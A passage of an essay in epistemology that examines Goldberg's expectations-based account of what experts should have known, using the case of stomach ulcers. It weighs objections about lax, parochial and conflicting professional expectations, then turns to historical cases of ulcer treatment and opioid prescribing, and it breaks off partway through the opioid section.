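# What experts should have known when their community's expectations are lax, parochial or in conflict

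## What does it mean to say that an expert should have known something?

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, a should-have-known claim is the claim that a person lacked knowledge that others were entitled to expect them to have. People often make such claims about experts, as when a patient says that a doctor should have known a treatment was outdated, or a client says that a lawyer should have known the law had changed. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has developed an influential account of these claims, called the expectations-based account, on which what a person in a given role should have known depends on what others may legitimately expect of someone in that role. The main objection to this account starts from the fact that expectations vary. A community may ask too little of its experts, keep to standards that nobody outside it shares, or disagree with a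 second community to which the same expert answers.

In ordinary speech, a speaker needs very little evidence about a person to say that they should have known something. A blog post by Pruss (2016) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who should know that her design needed more redundancy. The speaker need not know anything about Alice's history or state of mind, because it is enough that she is an engineer and that it is normal for engineers to know this. "Normal" can mean either what most engineers do know or what the standards of engineering require them to know, and Goldberg's account depends on the second meaning.

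Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, explains Goldberg's view through a doctor who believes that stress causes stomach ulcers and is unaware of the widely available evidence that bacteria cause them. Suppose also that the doctor qualified long ago, learned the stress theory as a student and has read nothing about ulcers since. When a patient comes to her with an ulcer, she recommends a quieter life and does not test him for an infection. The history of ulcer treatment includes real doctors like her.

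### The three conditions

Goldberg's *Should have known* (2017) contains the core of the account. Let S be the person and p the thing S did not know. S should have known that p when:

1. someone else has, or would have, legitimate expectations about S's epistemic condition;
2. S could meet those expectations only by knowing that p;
3. S does not know that p.

A person's "epistemic condition" covers what they know, what evidence they have and what inquiries they have carried out. In the ulcer case, p is the proposition that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. The patient expects his doctor to be up to date on common illnesses, she cannot be up to date on ulcers without knowing about the bacteria, and she does not know about them. The first two conditions together make it true that she *should know* about the bacteria, and adding the third makes it true that she *should have known*.

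The phrase "or would have" means that the patient need not have thought about his doctor's reading before he fell ill. Under the second condition, as Goldberg explains in a note, the person with the expectation may also have no idea what p is. They may expect only that S has been responsible in some particular way, where someone who had been responsible in that way would have come to know p. So the patient can hold his doctor to a standard whose content he could not state, as people who consult experts usually do.

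Goldberg thinks it uncontroversial that a person who meets all three conditions should have known. He spends most of the paper arguing that people sometimes meet all three, even when their own evidence left them in no position to know.

### Two kinds of expectation

A predictive expectation is a belief about what someone will probably do. To have a normative expectation of someone is to hold them to a standard and judge their performance by it. The account uses only the normative kind.

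Goldberg (2018), in *What we owe each other, epistemologically speaking*, distinguishes predictions from normative expectations by how people respond when they turn out to be wrong. Suppose you learn that your doctor does not know the best treatment for a common condition. If you had merely predicted that she would know, the rational response would be to drop the prediction. Instead, people keep the expectation and use it to criticise the doctor.

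Either kind of expectation can exist without the other. A patient who reads that half the doctors in his city have fallen behind on ulcers may predict that his own doctor has too, and still hold her to the standard. A reliable prediction may also carry no entitlement. Most football players run fast, as Goldberg points out, but no rule of football requires speed, so the rules do not entitle anyone to expect it of a player. Benton, in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, describes a professor who always returns her referee reports to journals within a week. Editors who know this reasonably expect her next report within a week, but she breaks no norm if it comes late. Benton intends the case as a challenge, since it is not obvious what a social practice must contain before people are entitled to demand something as well as predict it. Goldberg answers that the standards of the practice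 must themselves require the thing. This explains the football case, but it is harder to apply to a profession with few written rules, where an outsider may struggle to tell a standard from a habit.

### What entitles anyone to expect knowledge

An expectation can be firmly held and still be illegitimate. Goldberg imagines an imperious boss who expects every worker to know everything about running the business efficiently. The workers will fall short, but the boss will have no standing to reproach them. Legitimate expectations need a source, and Goldberg names two.

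One source is participation in a legitimate social practice. A person who takes up a role in such a practice gives others a right to expect that they will meet its standards for that role. Goldberg calls this right a practice-generated entitlement. Some professional standards are legal. A doctor who harms a patient through ignorance of a familiar condition may be liable for negligence, and a lawyer who does not know the relevant law may be disbarred. Professional organisations such as the American Medical Association write down other standards. Still others develop gradually without anyone drafting them, such as the general sense of what a family doctor ought to know about health. In his review of Goldberg's book *To the Best of Our Knowledge* (2018), Joshua Habgood-Coote gives the example of an expectation that general practitioners promptly read every issue of the *British Medical Journal*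 from cover to cover. If that expectation held, and the journal had covered the ulcer research, the doctor's ignorance would put her in breach of it.

A practice can be much smaller than a profession. In *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*, Matheson discusses Goldberg's case of a married couple, Jackie and Jill, who list what they have run out of on notes stuck to the refrigerator. Each is entitled to expect the other to read the notes before going shopping. When Jackie comes home without milk because she did not read them, Jill can fairly tell her that she should have known. In *Normative expectations in epistemology*, Goldberg (2021) adds institutional expectations and the expectations of friends.

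The other source is more general: moral and epistemic standards entitle people to expect certain things of one another whatever their jobs. Anyone may expect any believer to form beliefs by reliable means and to check them, at least minimally, for coherence. Goldberg's book calls these basic epistemic expectations. The argument is that cooperation would make no sense without them. In Simion's example, two people moving a sofa would have no reason to start if they could not count on each other to form reliable beliefs about where it is. Similarly, people may morally expect one another to notice the feelings of those around them. Goldberg has considered treating morality as one more social practice, which would merge the two sources, but colleagues who work on ethics made him doubt it.

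For experts, the first source matters most. The ulcer patient may believe that stress causes ulcers because his doctor told him so, and nobody would say that he should have known better. His doctor holds the same belief, perhaps on much the same grounds, but only she has taken on a role in which others rely on her to know.

Goldberg's book goes further than the 2017 paper by claiming that expectations explain standards. On this view, doctors ought to keep up with research because others are entitled to expect it of them, whereas most people would suppose that patients may expect it because doctors ought to do it. A review of *To the Best of Our Knowledge* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* likens this to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious or whether it is pious because they love it. The reversal has an advantage, which Simion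 grants before criticising the view. If expectations merely reflected standards that already existed, an account built on them would leave the standards unexplained. But the reversal also limits what a critic of a profession can say. Someone who thinks that doctors expect too little of each other cannot just cite a higher standard that doctors have failed to recognise. The critic has to find a fault in the expectations or in the practice behind them. For this, Goldberg provides legitimacy conditions, which a practice and its expectations must meet before they entitle anyone to expect anything.

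### Ignorance without warning and without blame

Goldberg is more interested in people who should have known something despite having no warning than in those who ignored one. In one of his cases, which Matheson reproduces, a lawyer called Minh spends most of a year mastering the law that bears on a lawsuit. A year later, he believes the law is the same, because he knows that this area of law rarely changes and a trusted colleague assures him that nothing has changed since he finished. In fact, there has been an important change. All of Minh's evidence supports his belief, but his clients are still entitled to expect him to check, whether or not he has reason to suspect a change.

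Suppose the ulcer doctor is in Minh's position because a respected senior colleague has told her that the causes of ulcers are settled and that there is nothing new to read. Her evidence now supports both the stress theory and the belief that further reading would be a waste of time. On Goldberg's account, she still should have known about the bacteria, because the three conditions concern what others may expect of her, not what her evidence supports. On this account, people are answerable to evidence they should have had, whatever reasons they had for thinking it would make no difference. Goldberg's *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016) calls this doctrine Epistemic Strict Liability, after the legal rule that makes people answerable for some harms whether or not they were at fault.

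Matheson agrees with Goldberg that Minh has violated a legitimate expectation, but allows that readers may be less sure that something is wrong with Minh's belief than with Jackie's. He rejects Goldberg's further conclusion that Minh's belief is unjustified. He defends evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified whenever it fits the evidence the person has at the time, and he thinks the flaw lies in how Minh got his evidence.

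An objector may also appeal to the principle that "ought implies can" and argue that the doctor can't be expected to have known if she had no reasonable way of finding out. Goldberg replies that "should have known" often reflects what others rightly expect, and that he sees no reason to limit those expectations to what was possible for the person at the time. This may seem to conflict with his view that the imperious boss's demands are illegitimate partly because no ordinary human could meet them, but the two positions are consistent if the question is what people in the role can do. Competent doctors in general can keep up with research on a common illness, even if one doctor's circumstances stopped her, whereas no worker can know everything about a business.

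Falling below this strict standard does not always make a person blameworthy, on Goldberg's view. He assumes that people who are to blame for their ignorance should have known, but he denies that everyone who should have known is to blame. Blame may require more, such as awareness of doing wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports that philosophers have long disputed whether blame requires that awareness, which the ulcer doctor lacked. In a passage that Benton quotes, Goldberg writes that people who violate legitimate expectations are blameworthy "unless excused". The senior colleague's assurance might well excuse the doctor, but she would still have fallen below the standard, and her patient would still have gone without the right treatment.

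Excusing an expert is therefore different from holding her to a low standard. When we excuse the doctor, we accept that others were entitled to expect the knowledge, and we forgive her for lacking it. If nobody was entitled to expect it, she did not fall short by lacking it, so there is nothing to excuse.

Goldberg also concludes that the doctor's belief that stress causes ulcers may be unjustified even if it fits all the evidence she has, because the studies she was expected to read count against it. Epistemologists call it normative defeat when a belief loses its justification because of evidence that the believer should have had but did not.

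### The same doctor in three communities

Habgood-Coote observes that, on Goldberg's account, the expectations attached to roles are relative to communities, although only legitimate practices produce them. The objection relies on this relativity. It uses a case in which everything about the ulcer doctor is the same, including her training, her unread journals and her patient, but the people around her have different expectations.

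Expectations are lax when they fall short of what experts' work requires. Suppose doctors and their patients no longer expect doctors to read new research. The first condition then appears to fail, in which case it is no longer true that the doctor should have known about the bacteria.

Parochial expectations hold only within one place, culture or professional circle. Suppose doctors everywhere else expect their colleagues to know about the bacteria, while those in her town are content with the stress theory. If she doesn't know about the bacteria, she seems to fall short of the standard everywhere except where she practises.

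Expectations conflict when they come from two or more communities and one person cannot meet them all. Suppose the doctor belongs to two medical bodies. One expects its members to accept the bacterial explanation, and the other expects them to treat the stress theory as settled. She cannot meet both expectations, and the three conditions do not rank one above the other.

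## Can a profession excuse its members' ignorance by expecting too little of them?

The ulcer doctor in the community with lax expectations makes the same mistake as she would anywhere else, and her patient goes without the same treatment, yet on the expectations-based account it seems false that she should have known. As an argument against the account, the case runs as follows:

1. An expert should have known something only if others have, or would have, a legitimate expectation that she could meet only by knowing it.
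2. A profession and the people it serves can come to expect so little that nobody expects its members to know something their work requires.
3. When nobody in the practice expects a member to know it, nobody has, or would have, a legitimate expectation of that kind.
4. So it is false that a member of such a profession who lacks the knowledge should have had it.
5. But some of these members, including the ulcer doctor, should have had it.
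6. So the first premise is false.

The first premise goes further than Goldberg's three conditions. Taken literally, his conditions are only sufficient, so he could allow that some people should have known for other reasons. But he also holds that epistemic standards exist because people are entitled to expect things of each other. If a standard applied to the doctor even though no one was entitled to expect her to meet it, that would be a counterexample to his view.

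The replies deny different premises. Simion denies premise 1 because she thinks what a person should believe depends on the evidence within reach, not on what others expect. Matheson also denies it in *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*, looking instead at whether the person gathered evidence responsibly. Goldberg's defenders can deny premise 3 by pointing to expectations that bind everyone, whatever their profession. They might also stress the words "would have" and argue that patients would expect more if they understood what was at stake. Patients probably would, but they would do so because they had learned what treating ulcers requires, and then their expectation no longer explains the standard. One could also accept step 4 and deny premise 5, concluding that the doctor in the lax community did not fall short of what she should have done.

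### Missing expectations and corrupt ones

If the doctor's colleagues do not expect her to read about ulcers, an expectation is missing and she has no duty to read. If they expect her to uphold the stress theory and ignore anyone who questions it, the expectation is corrupt and creates a false duty. She would then breach that duty by reading about the bacteria and changing her treatment.

Goldberg argues that the expectations of an unjust or unethical practice are illegitimate and cannot justify criticising anyone, and that an epistemologist may reject the verdicts of a community that relies on them. Suppose his conditions for legitimacy rule out the expectation that doctors uphold the stress theory. The doctor's colleagues would no longer be entitled to hold her to that theory, but nobody would thereby become entitled to expect her to know about the bacteria. Missing expectations are therefore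 a harder problem for Goldberg than corrupt ones.

Goldberg comes close to accepting the result in one case. He imagines a libertarian community whose members prize self-reliance and trust nobody's word until they have confirmed that the person is reliable. They expect little of each other, so there are fewer ways for them to lose knowledge through normative defeat. He describes the higher risk of such defeat in other communities as a tradeoff for spreading knowledge easily. This is plausible for the libertarians because they do their own checking, but patients in the lax community take their doctor's word just as patients elsewhere do, and they get nothing in return for the lower standard. The libertarian case therefore gives little support for denying premise 5.

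### Simion's scope problem

Simion gives the fullest version of the objection and directs it at Goldberg's whole theory of epistemic norms. Goldberg derives basic epistemic expectations from the needs of cooperation, so Simion infers that the norms apply only to the extent that people share information and act together. She calls this the scope problem and illustrates it with two imaginary societies, which might be called the silent society and the distrustful society.

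Members of the silent society share information and cooperate on a wide range of matters, but they have no practice of doing so about sexual assault. So they are not entitled to expect each other's beliefs on that subject to be reliable, coherent or sensitive to testimony. Any norm they have of taking one another's word would not cover the word of victims. Suppose a man believes that his friend is innocent, and then a woman tells him that the friend sexually assaulted her. Her testimony would not count against his belief, and he could keep it. Simion thinks this is clearly wrong, because a society could then weaken victims' testimony as evidence just by becoming more sexist.

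The distrustful society does have a practice concerning sexual assault, which is to distrust anyone who reports it. This creates an expectation that people will not believe victims, so members have a standing reason to discount a victim's word before they hear it. Simion considers this corrupt expectation even worse for Goldberg than the silent society's lack of one.

She considers two rejoinders on his behalf. One is that cooperating on some subjects entitles people to expect reliable belief on every subject. She answers that legitimate expectations vary with place, since she is entitled to expect people in Eastern Europe, but not people in Canada, to know a lot about Eastern European history. This answer is weak. Her example concerns how much people know, whereas basic epistemic expectations concern how they form the beliefs they have. A Canadian may know nothing about Romanian history,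 but if she forms a belief about it, others are still entitled to expect that she didn't make it up. Goldberg could add that cooperating on one subject makes people depend on each other's beliefs about other subjects. People who cooperate in hiring staff, policing streets and raising children depend on each other's beliefs about who is dangerous, even if they have no practice of discussing assault. So basic epistemic expectations may well extend to every subject. That would help the woman whose testimony the man ignored, but not the ulcer patient, because his doctor's failure was that she didn't read what she should have.

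The other rejoinder is that Goldberg requires reliability, and victims' testimony is highly reliable. Simion replies that, on Goldberg's view, reliability alone does not give a society reason to have a practice, because cooperation must supply a reason too. Her reply works for the silent society, because Goldberg uses reliability to screen practices that already exist, and screening cannot add a missing one. The same holds for a profession with no habit of reading journals, however reliable the journals are.

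In the case of the distrustful society, she argues that people can fail to believe any number of truths without being at fault, but can't believe any number of falsehoods, so disbelief doesn't have to be reliable in the way belief does. This is true of people who merely withhold judgement, but those who disbelieve a victim usually conclude that she is lying or mistaken, and most of these beliefs are false. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* piece on *To the Best of Our Knowledge*, Goldberg requires the standards of a practice to help the people it covers form reliable beliefs. A rule of distrusting reliable witnesses makes people's beliefs less reliable.

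Simion's remaining answer involves an evil demon who will destroy humanity if people stop distrusting victims. Everyone, including women, then has good practical reason to continue, and she concludes that on Goldberg's view even this practice can generate legitimate expectations. A remark by Goldberg that Benton quotes seems to support this, since it traces people's entitlements to "nothing deeper than the practical rationality" of exchanging information. But in the same remark Goldberg argues that exchanging information is rational *only if* people's expectations of each other are legitimate. The demon's threat gives people a reason to distrust victims whether or not anyone is entitled to expect it of them, so it is no evidence of such an entitlement. Goldberg also requires a practice to be fair and moral, as Habgood-Coote notes in his review of *To the Best of Our Knowledge*, and distrusting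 victims is neither. If that requirement is defensible, Goldberg has an adequate reply about the distrustful society.

A less dramatic point in the same chapter is a stronger objection where professions are concerned. Simion observes that cooperation may require less reliability than knowledge does. People reason about probability with mental shortcuts that are quick and easy but regularly lead to elementary mistakes, and some psychologists think natural selection favoured the shortcuts because they work well enough. A profession can get by in a similar way. Ulcers flare up and settle down, and patients often feel better after a rest, so doctors and patients could cooperate contentedly for decades on the stress theory, and their cooperation would give nobody a reason to expect more.

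*The true, the good and the justified* (Gélineau 2025) raises a related difficulty for views on which people ought to hold whatever true beliefs it is useful to communities for them to hold. Such views could permit trading true beliefs for false ones across a community whenever the community benefited, and they give no satisfying account of what an isolated person should believe. Goldberg's argument starts from what cooperation presupposes, not from what benefits a community, so it does not lead directly to such trades. But it does face the problem of isolated people, and the equivalent problem of specialists on whom nobody happens to rely.

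### A minimum that no profession can lower

Goldberg's strongest defence draws on the general moral and epistemic expectations in *Should have known*. These do not come from joining a particular practice, so no profession can cancel them. Even if nobody in medicine expects the doctor to read, anyone is still entitled to expect her to form her beliefs reliably and to take care not to harm people. If so, premise 3 is false, and the members of every profession must meet some minimum standard, however little their colleagues expect.

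The epistemic part of this minimum standard requires less than it seems to. The ulcer doctor learned the stress theory from teachers who were right about most of medicine, and trusting such teachers is normally a reliable way to form beliefs. Her beliefs also fit together, unless she thinks both that medicine changes quickly and that her old lessons must still be right. Her patient, who believes the stress theory on her word, is in much the same position. If a critic calls her method unreliable because it relies on old lessons in a subject that keeps changing, then taking the word of doctors who use that method is unreliable too, and the patient also falls short of the standard. Basic epistemic expectations are the same for everyone, so they cannot explain why she should have known and he need not have.

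They also apply only to beliefs that a person has. Suppose a doctor has no opinion about what causes ulcers and sends her patients home with only reassurance. She may be the more ignorant of the two doctors, even though she has formed no belief unreliably and has not contradicted herself.

The same moral expectation can require more of experts, because what it demands depends on the work a person does. We may expect anyone who undertakes to treat the sick to take reasonable care to learn how. Goldberg describes a similar ethical obligation on speakers, who ought to have whatever authority others can reasonably expect, given what they assert and the setting. The doctor who tells her patient in the consulting room that stress caused his ulcer takes on a heavier obligation than a friend who makes the same guess over dinner.

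How much specialist knowledge a general duty of care requires depends on what counts as reasonable. In the ulcer case, the evidence is widely available and takes little time to read, and patients suffer when their doctor doesn't know it, so the doctor falls short on any sensible view. Other cases are less clear. No doctor can read everything, and if a single report in a minor journal describes a dangerous reaction to an ulcer drug, the general duty does not settle whether she should follow that journal, rely on a yearly summary or wait for an official warning. Professions usually settle such questions through their own expectations, so a lax profession will expect too little. The general duty therefore rules out gross ignorance, but much of what separates a good specialist from a mediocre one goes beyond what it requires.

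A duty to avoid harm also requires experts to know less when little is at stake for other people. An authority on an extinct language who ignores inscriptions found over the past thirty years may harm nobody, so that duty gives us little reason to criticize him. Most scholars would still think he should have known about the inscriptions.

Simion rejects appeals to morality on other grounds. She notes that most theorists of blame think people who do wrong in ignorance are morally to blame only if their ignorance is itself their fault, so the moral failure depends on an epistemic one. She also describes Mary, whose husband works late, comes home smelling of floral perfume and keeps having coffee with a colleague. Mary trusts him and never wonders whether he is having an affair. Simion suggests that Mary's trust is morally beyond reproach, but that she is not justified in believing he is faithful.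 These points count against the view that *every* failure to respond to evidence is a moral failure. Goldberg needs only the narrower claim that morality sets a minimum for people whose ignorance endangers others. The point about blame hardly affects his position, since he thinks a person can be blameless and still fail to know what she should have known.

But Goldberg can use the floor defence only if he keeps moral expectations independent of any social practice. He has considered the possibility that morality is one more social practice. If it were, a society's moral expectations could be lax too, which would lower the floor. If he does keep them independent, a critic can ask why the patient's need for treatment isn't enough to explain what the doctor should have known, whatever anyone expected.

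### What is normal for an engineer

In *Should know*, Pruss (2016) reads everyday claims that someone should have known something as claims about what is normal for people in that role. If "normal" means *usual*, widespread ignorance in a profession excuses its members. Once most engineers no longer know how much redundancy a design needs, it is no longer true that any particular engineer should know. If "normal" means *proper*, most or even all engineers can fail to know what they should.

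One of Pruss's examples makes sense only on the second meaning. Pruss says that a man called Carl should have known that genocide is wrong, and that anyone who doesn't know this is a defective human being, even if disease or other people's influence made him so. If most people in Carl's society came to approve of genocide, his ignorance would be common, but on Pruss's view he would be no less defective.

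But Carl's role is that of a human being, and Pruss believes that human beings normally have a moral law "written in their hearts". Nobody would say the same about the rules of engineering, which people made up. If engineers have stopped allowing for redundancy, something other than their current practice has to make it proper to allow for it. The obvious candidate is that structures without enough redundancy are more likely to fail. That is a fact about what engineers build and what their work is for, and it holds however little people expect of engineers.

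Pruss also distinguishes failing in a role from being morally blameworthy. If Alice's education was so poor that she could not have known better, he says, we might remove her from the profession but should not blame her. The same applies to every member of a profession that trains them all badly. A lax profession can therefore excuse its members from blame, since it would be harsh to blame the ulcer doctor for failing to do what nobody around her did or taught her to do. A critic of Goldberg can agree and still hold that the doctor should have known.

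### Evidence within reach and responsible inquiry

A critic who denies premise 1 needs another way to decide what a person should have known. Simion (2024), in *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators*, starts from a definition of evidence. A fact *e* is evidence for a proposition *p*, for a person S, if and only if S is in a position to know *e* and

P(*p* | *e*) > P(*p*),

where P is probability given all of S's evidence. In words, *e* must be within S's reach and must make *p* more likely. The limits on reach are of three kinds. Some facts are of a type that S cannot access or process, as when a three-year-old sees a car in the driveway and cannot infer that its owner is home. Some are too many to take in at once, like everything at the edge of one's vision. Others lie where people have no reason to look, such as a letter under the doormat as opposed to the newspaper on the table. When S fails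 to take up evidence that is easily within reach, S's mind is malfunctioning, much as lungs malfunction when they fail to take in oxygen.

Simion's account works well for the silent society. The man can easily hear and understand what the woman tells him, so her testimony is evidence for him whatever his society expects. He cannot use his prejudice against believing women as an excuse, because Simion asks what people with his kind of mind can take in and ignores individual biases.

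The ulcer doctor is a harder case. Simion distinguishes being in a position to know something from being in a position to *come* to know it, which first requires a step such as turning round, going into another room or making a telephone call. The doctor is in the second position because she would have to fetch the journals and read them. In her argument against Goldberg, Simion describes two detectives. Greg glances around a crime scene, misses the evidence and does not conclude that the butler did it. Dave finds conclusive evidence but still does not conclude it, because the butler is his friend. Both fall short of what people expect of detectives, and Simion objects that an account based on expectations cannot distinguish them. Her own account can, because only Dave resists evidence that he has. But the ulcer doctor is like Greg in lacking the evidence, and a lax profession permits this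 kind of ignorance.

Simion therefore needs something more for experts. Flores, in *Resistance to Evidence, by Mona Simion*, points out that Simion lets a person's social role help settle which evidence is available to them. Recent developments in medicine count as available to a doctor, who has a duty to follow them, but not to the general public. Flores asks why Simion does not then base epistemic norms on social life in the first place. Simion bases them on the biological function of human cognition, and Flores argues that biological norms can be as bad as social ones. For example, a uterus has the function of nourishing a fetus, but this puts no pressure on anyone to become pregnant. Flores mentions a social alternative from the philosopher Fleisher, who bases epistemic norms only on social practices that actually promote epistemic aims. That would exclude the distrustful society's practice.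 It would also help where expectations are missing, if a doctor could fail the aims of medicine in a way that no colleague had thought to complain about.

Matheson keeps the ordinary notion of justification and adds a second. A belief is *robustly justified* when it fits the person's evidence and the person has gathered evidence responsibly. The ulcer doctor's belief may meet the first requirement, but it fails the second. Matheson thinks a person can have knowledge without robust justification. He imagines a football fan, Sally, who avoids all news of a match so that she can watch it later, until a friend tells her the score. She then knows the score, even though she did not gather evidence responsibly.

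In one of Matheson's cases, a lawyer called Lenny has not learned the law that bears on his clients' case, and his evidence misleadingly suggests that they are liable. His clients leave a phone message dismissing him, then call again to keep him on, before he hears about either call. Matheson argues that, on Goldberg's account, Lenny's belief regains its justification with the first call and loses it with the second, although Lenny has learned nothing in between. A profession that lowers its expectations has the same effect on all its members as the first call has on Lenny. Robust justification need not change with the calls, since it depends on how Lenny gathered his evidence while he was working for the clients.

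### The pharmacist and the baker

A rival to Goldberg's account should explain why experts must know things that other people need not. Suppose a pharmacist and a baker both believe that two common medicines are safe to take together, because the same doctor told them so years ago. A recent bulletin warns that the combination is dangerous, but neither has read it. The pharmacist, unlike the baker, should have known about the danger.

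Simion's limits on what a person can take in do not distinguish the pharmacist from the baker, because both have the same kind of mind. Their surroundings differ, since the bulletin is probably in the pharmacy and not in the bakery. But the baker would have no duty to study it even if someone left a copy on his kitchen table. The difference must come from their roles. Flores explains that, on Simion's view, roles have functions. A pharmacist's function includes supplying medicines safely, while a baker's is to make bread, so their functions distinguish them without reference to what anyone expects.

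Basing the standard on a profession's function may not protect it for long if the profession is lax. According to Flores, Simion holds that an effect is something's function only if the benefits of that effect help to explain why the thing exists. If the same holds for social roles, their functions can change. If pharmacists had given up checking for drug interactions generations ago, the profession might survive because customers like quick service. Its function would then be quick service rather than knowledge of interactions.

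Matheson's account depends on what "responsible" means, which he doesn't explain. He mentions that we expect pharmacists to know about side effects because of professional norms. If being responsible means following the norms of one's profession, then a lax profession can excuse its members after all. If it means taking care in proportion to the harm a mistake could do, the pharmacist must read the bulletin because her customers will swallow the medicines, while the baker may ignore it because nobody will act on his opinion. The second reading also correctly implies that a baker who starts advising customers about their pills must read it too.

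More depends on the pharmacist's beliefs because people bring their prescriptions to her and don't check them themselves. This reliance is a social fact, and a society that divided its work differently might have given the task to someone else. So neither critic can explain the difference without mentioning how people depend on one another. They can still deny that expectations determine how much the pharmacist must know once the task is hers.

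This also helps distinguish lax expectations from expectations that have fallen for good reason. The reviewer of *To the Best of Our Knowledge* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* remarks that people used to expect each other to know their way around the places where they lived, but now they use their phones. Nobody gets lost as a result. Similarly, pharmacists could stop learning about drug interactions if prescribing doctors reliably checked for them. In the lax medical community, however, nobody took over the reading about ulcers when doctors stopped doing it.

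## How do professions come to expect too little?

The lax medical community is imaginary, but real professions have also asked less of their members than the work required. One cause is slack, where good evidence is available and nobody tries to suppress it, but the profession is slow to require its members to learn it. Another is capture, where those who gain from the members' ignorance have shaped the standards. A third is the normalisation of deviance, where a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own safety standards. Ulcer treatment, opioid prescribing and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* illustrate these causes, although none is a pure case.

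### Slack: bacteria and ulcers

The Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall described bacteria in patients' inflamed stomachs in 1983. *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard 1997) gives reasons to count the profession's delay from a later date. Warren and Marshall's first large study, of 100 patients, found the bacteria in all 13 who had ulcers just below the stomach, but this was only a correlation. In a trial published in 1988, Marshall and his colleagues gave 100 infected ulcer patients either an acid-reducing drug or a bismuth compound, each with an antibiotic or a placebo. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients who no longer had the bacteria and in 61% of those who still did. Thagard describes the evidence of the mid-1980s as meager, but by the 1990s several teams had done the necessary experiments. In February 1994, an expert panel convened by the US National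 Institutes of Health concluded that infected ulcer patients need antibiotics.

Until then doctors had some reason to blame acid. Science-Based Medicine's *H. Pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* notes that acid-reducing treatment healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, although the ulcers usually came back when treatment stopped. The same article describes John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner who began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958. Ten years later, the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas for preparing an unapproved medicine and publicising it. Lykoudis was right about the cause, but he never identified the bacterium and had little evidence to offer sceptics except his patients' recoveries. His colleagues could reasonably doubt him, but they had less excuse for refusing the trial he asked for.

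No single authority led the profession to give up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Researchers had already abandoned it by 1954, according to *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021), which analysed the literature of the preceding decade. Historians have often blamed the end of this research on a study that the American gastroenterologist Palmer did that year. He looked for bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people and found none, but his method could not detect the relevant kind.

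By the time of the NIH panel, most doctors seem to have heard that bacteria cause ulcers. The CDC's *Knowledge About Causes of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1997) drew on surveys from 1994 and 1996 in which about 90% of doctors named *Helicobacter pylori* as the main cause. Fendrick, Hirth and Chernew (1996), in *Differences between generalist and specialist physicians regarding Helicobacter pylori*, surveyed 4,500 American doctors shortly after the panel reported. Among those who replied, 99% of gastroenterologists had adopted treatment to eradicate the bacteria, but about a third of primary-care doctors had never prescribed it. Only 30% replied, and doctors who had kept up may have been more likely to do so.

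Prescribing changed much less. In 1995, American doctors still treated about 75% of ulcers mainly with acid-reducing drugs and only 5% with antibiotics, according to *Time Trends of Physician Visits and Treatment Patterns of Peptic-Ulcer Disease* (Munnangi and Sonnenberg, 1997). *Influence of the NIH Consensus Conference on Helicobacter Pylori on Physician Prescribing* (Thamer, Ray and colleagues, 1998) examined 12,737 outpatient ulcer visits in Pennsylvania's public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Antibiotic prescribing rose from 6.5% in January 1993 to 10.2% in February 1996, but the researchers could not attribute the increase to the panel.

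Such figures exaggerate the failure somewhat. Antibiotics usually cure an ulcer within a couple of weeks, so those patients stop coming, while patients on acid-reducing drugs may return for years. But doctors were also failing to look for the infection. *How do clinicians practicing in the U.S. manage Helicobacter pylori-related gastrointestinal diseases?* (1998) reports a 1996 survey of 5,994 American doctors, with a 52% response rate. At least 88% of each group of doctors said they would treat the infection in a confirmed ulcer. Yet among doctors who treated symptoms without first establishing the cause, more than 95% said they would prescribe acid-reducing drugs. Even the 88% may be too high, because postal surveys record what doctors would do in ideal conditions, according to the Italian study *Do Primary Care Physicians Underprescribe Antibiotics for Peptic Ulcer Disease?*

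By 1996, a doctor who had never heard of the bacteria was unusual. More typically, a doctor knew that bacteria cause most ulcers but did not find out whether they had caused her patient's. Specialists seem to have expected more of each other than family doctors did, but according to the CDC, even specialists gave acid-reducing drugs without testing to about 30% of patients with first-time ulcer symptoms, compared with about 50% for family doctors.

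Drug companies had a motive to keep doctors ignorant, because acid-reducing drugs were among the most lucrative ever sold. But Thagard reports that the makers of the leading brands did not resist the bacterial theory of ulcers, which is why the case counts as slack. The companies influenced doctors less directly. Many doctors relied on newsletters and drug company announcements instead of reading clinical trials, and no company had much reason to advertise a cure made from cheap generic antibiotics. Some patients learned about the cure from newspapers and had to tell their doctors.

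Even a doctor who followed the journals could have misjudged the cause of ulcers from how often each possible cause was mentioned. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly the literature up to a given date associated ulcers with bacterial infection and with stress. By a simple count of how often the terms appeared together, infection did not overtake stress until 2001. The researchers concluded that such counts are a poor guide to the evidence.

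Under the expectations-based account, what an ordinary family doctor should have known about ulcers depends on the year. The account does not require her to know in 1986 that bacteria cause ulcers, which seems right because nobody had shown it. In 1995, there was a published recommendation to treat the infection. If the standards of medicine include such recommendations, she should have known, even if most of her colleagues were ignoring them. The account is hardest to defend for the few years before the panel met. Good trials had appeared in leading journals, but no official body had told family doctors what to do, and their colleagues did not expect them to read the trials. Patients generally expected doctors to keep up, but if that meant only doing what other family doctors did, the account does not require her to know what the trials showed, even though her patients' ulcers kept returning.

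### Capture: opioids and addiction

*Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics* (Porter and Jick, 1980) was a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Porter and Jick had searched the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one in 3,000. They did not say how long the patients had taken the drugs or whether anyone had followed them after they left hospital. The letter was therefore very weak evidence about people who take opioids at home for months or years.

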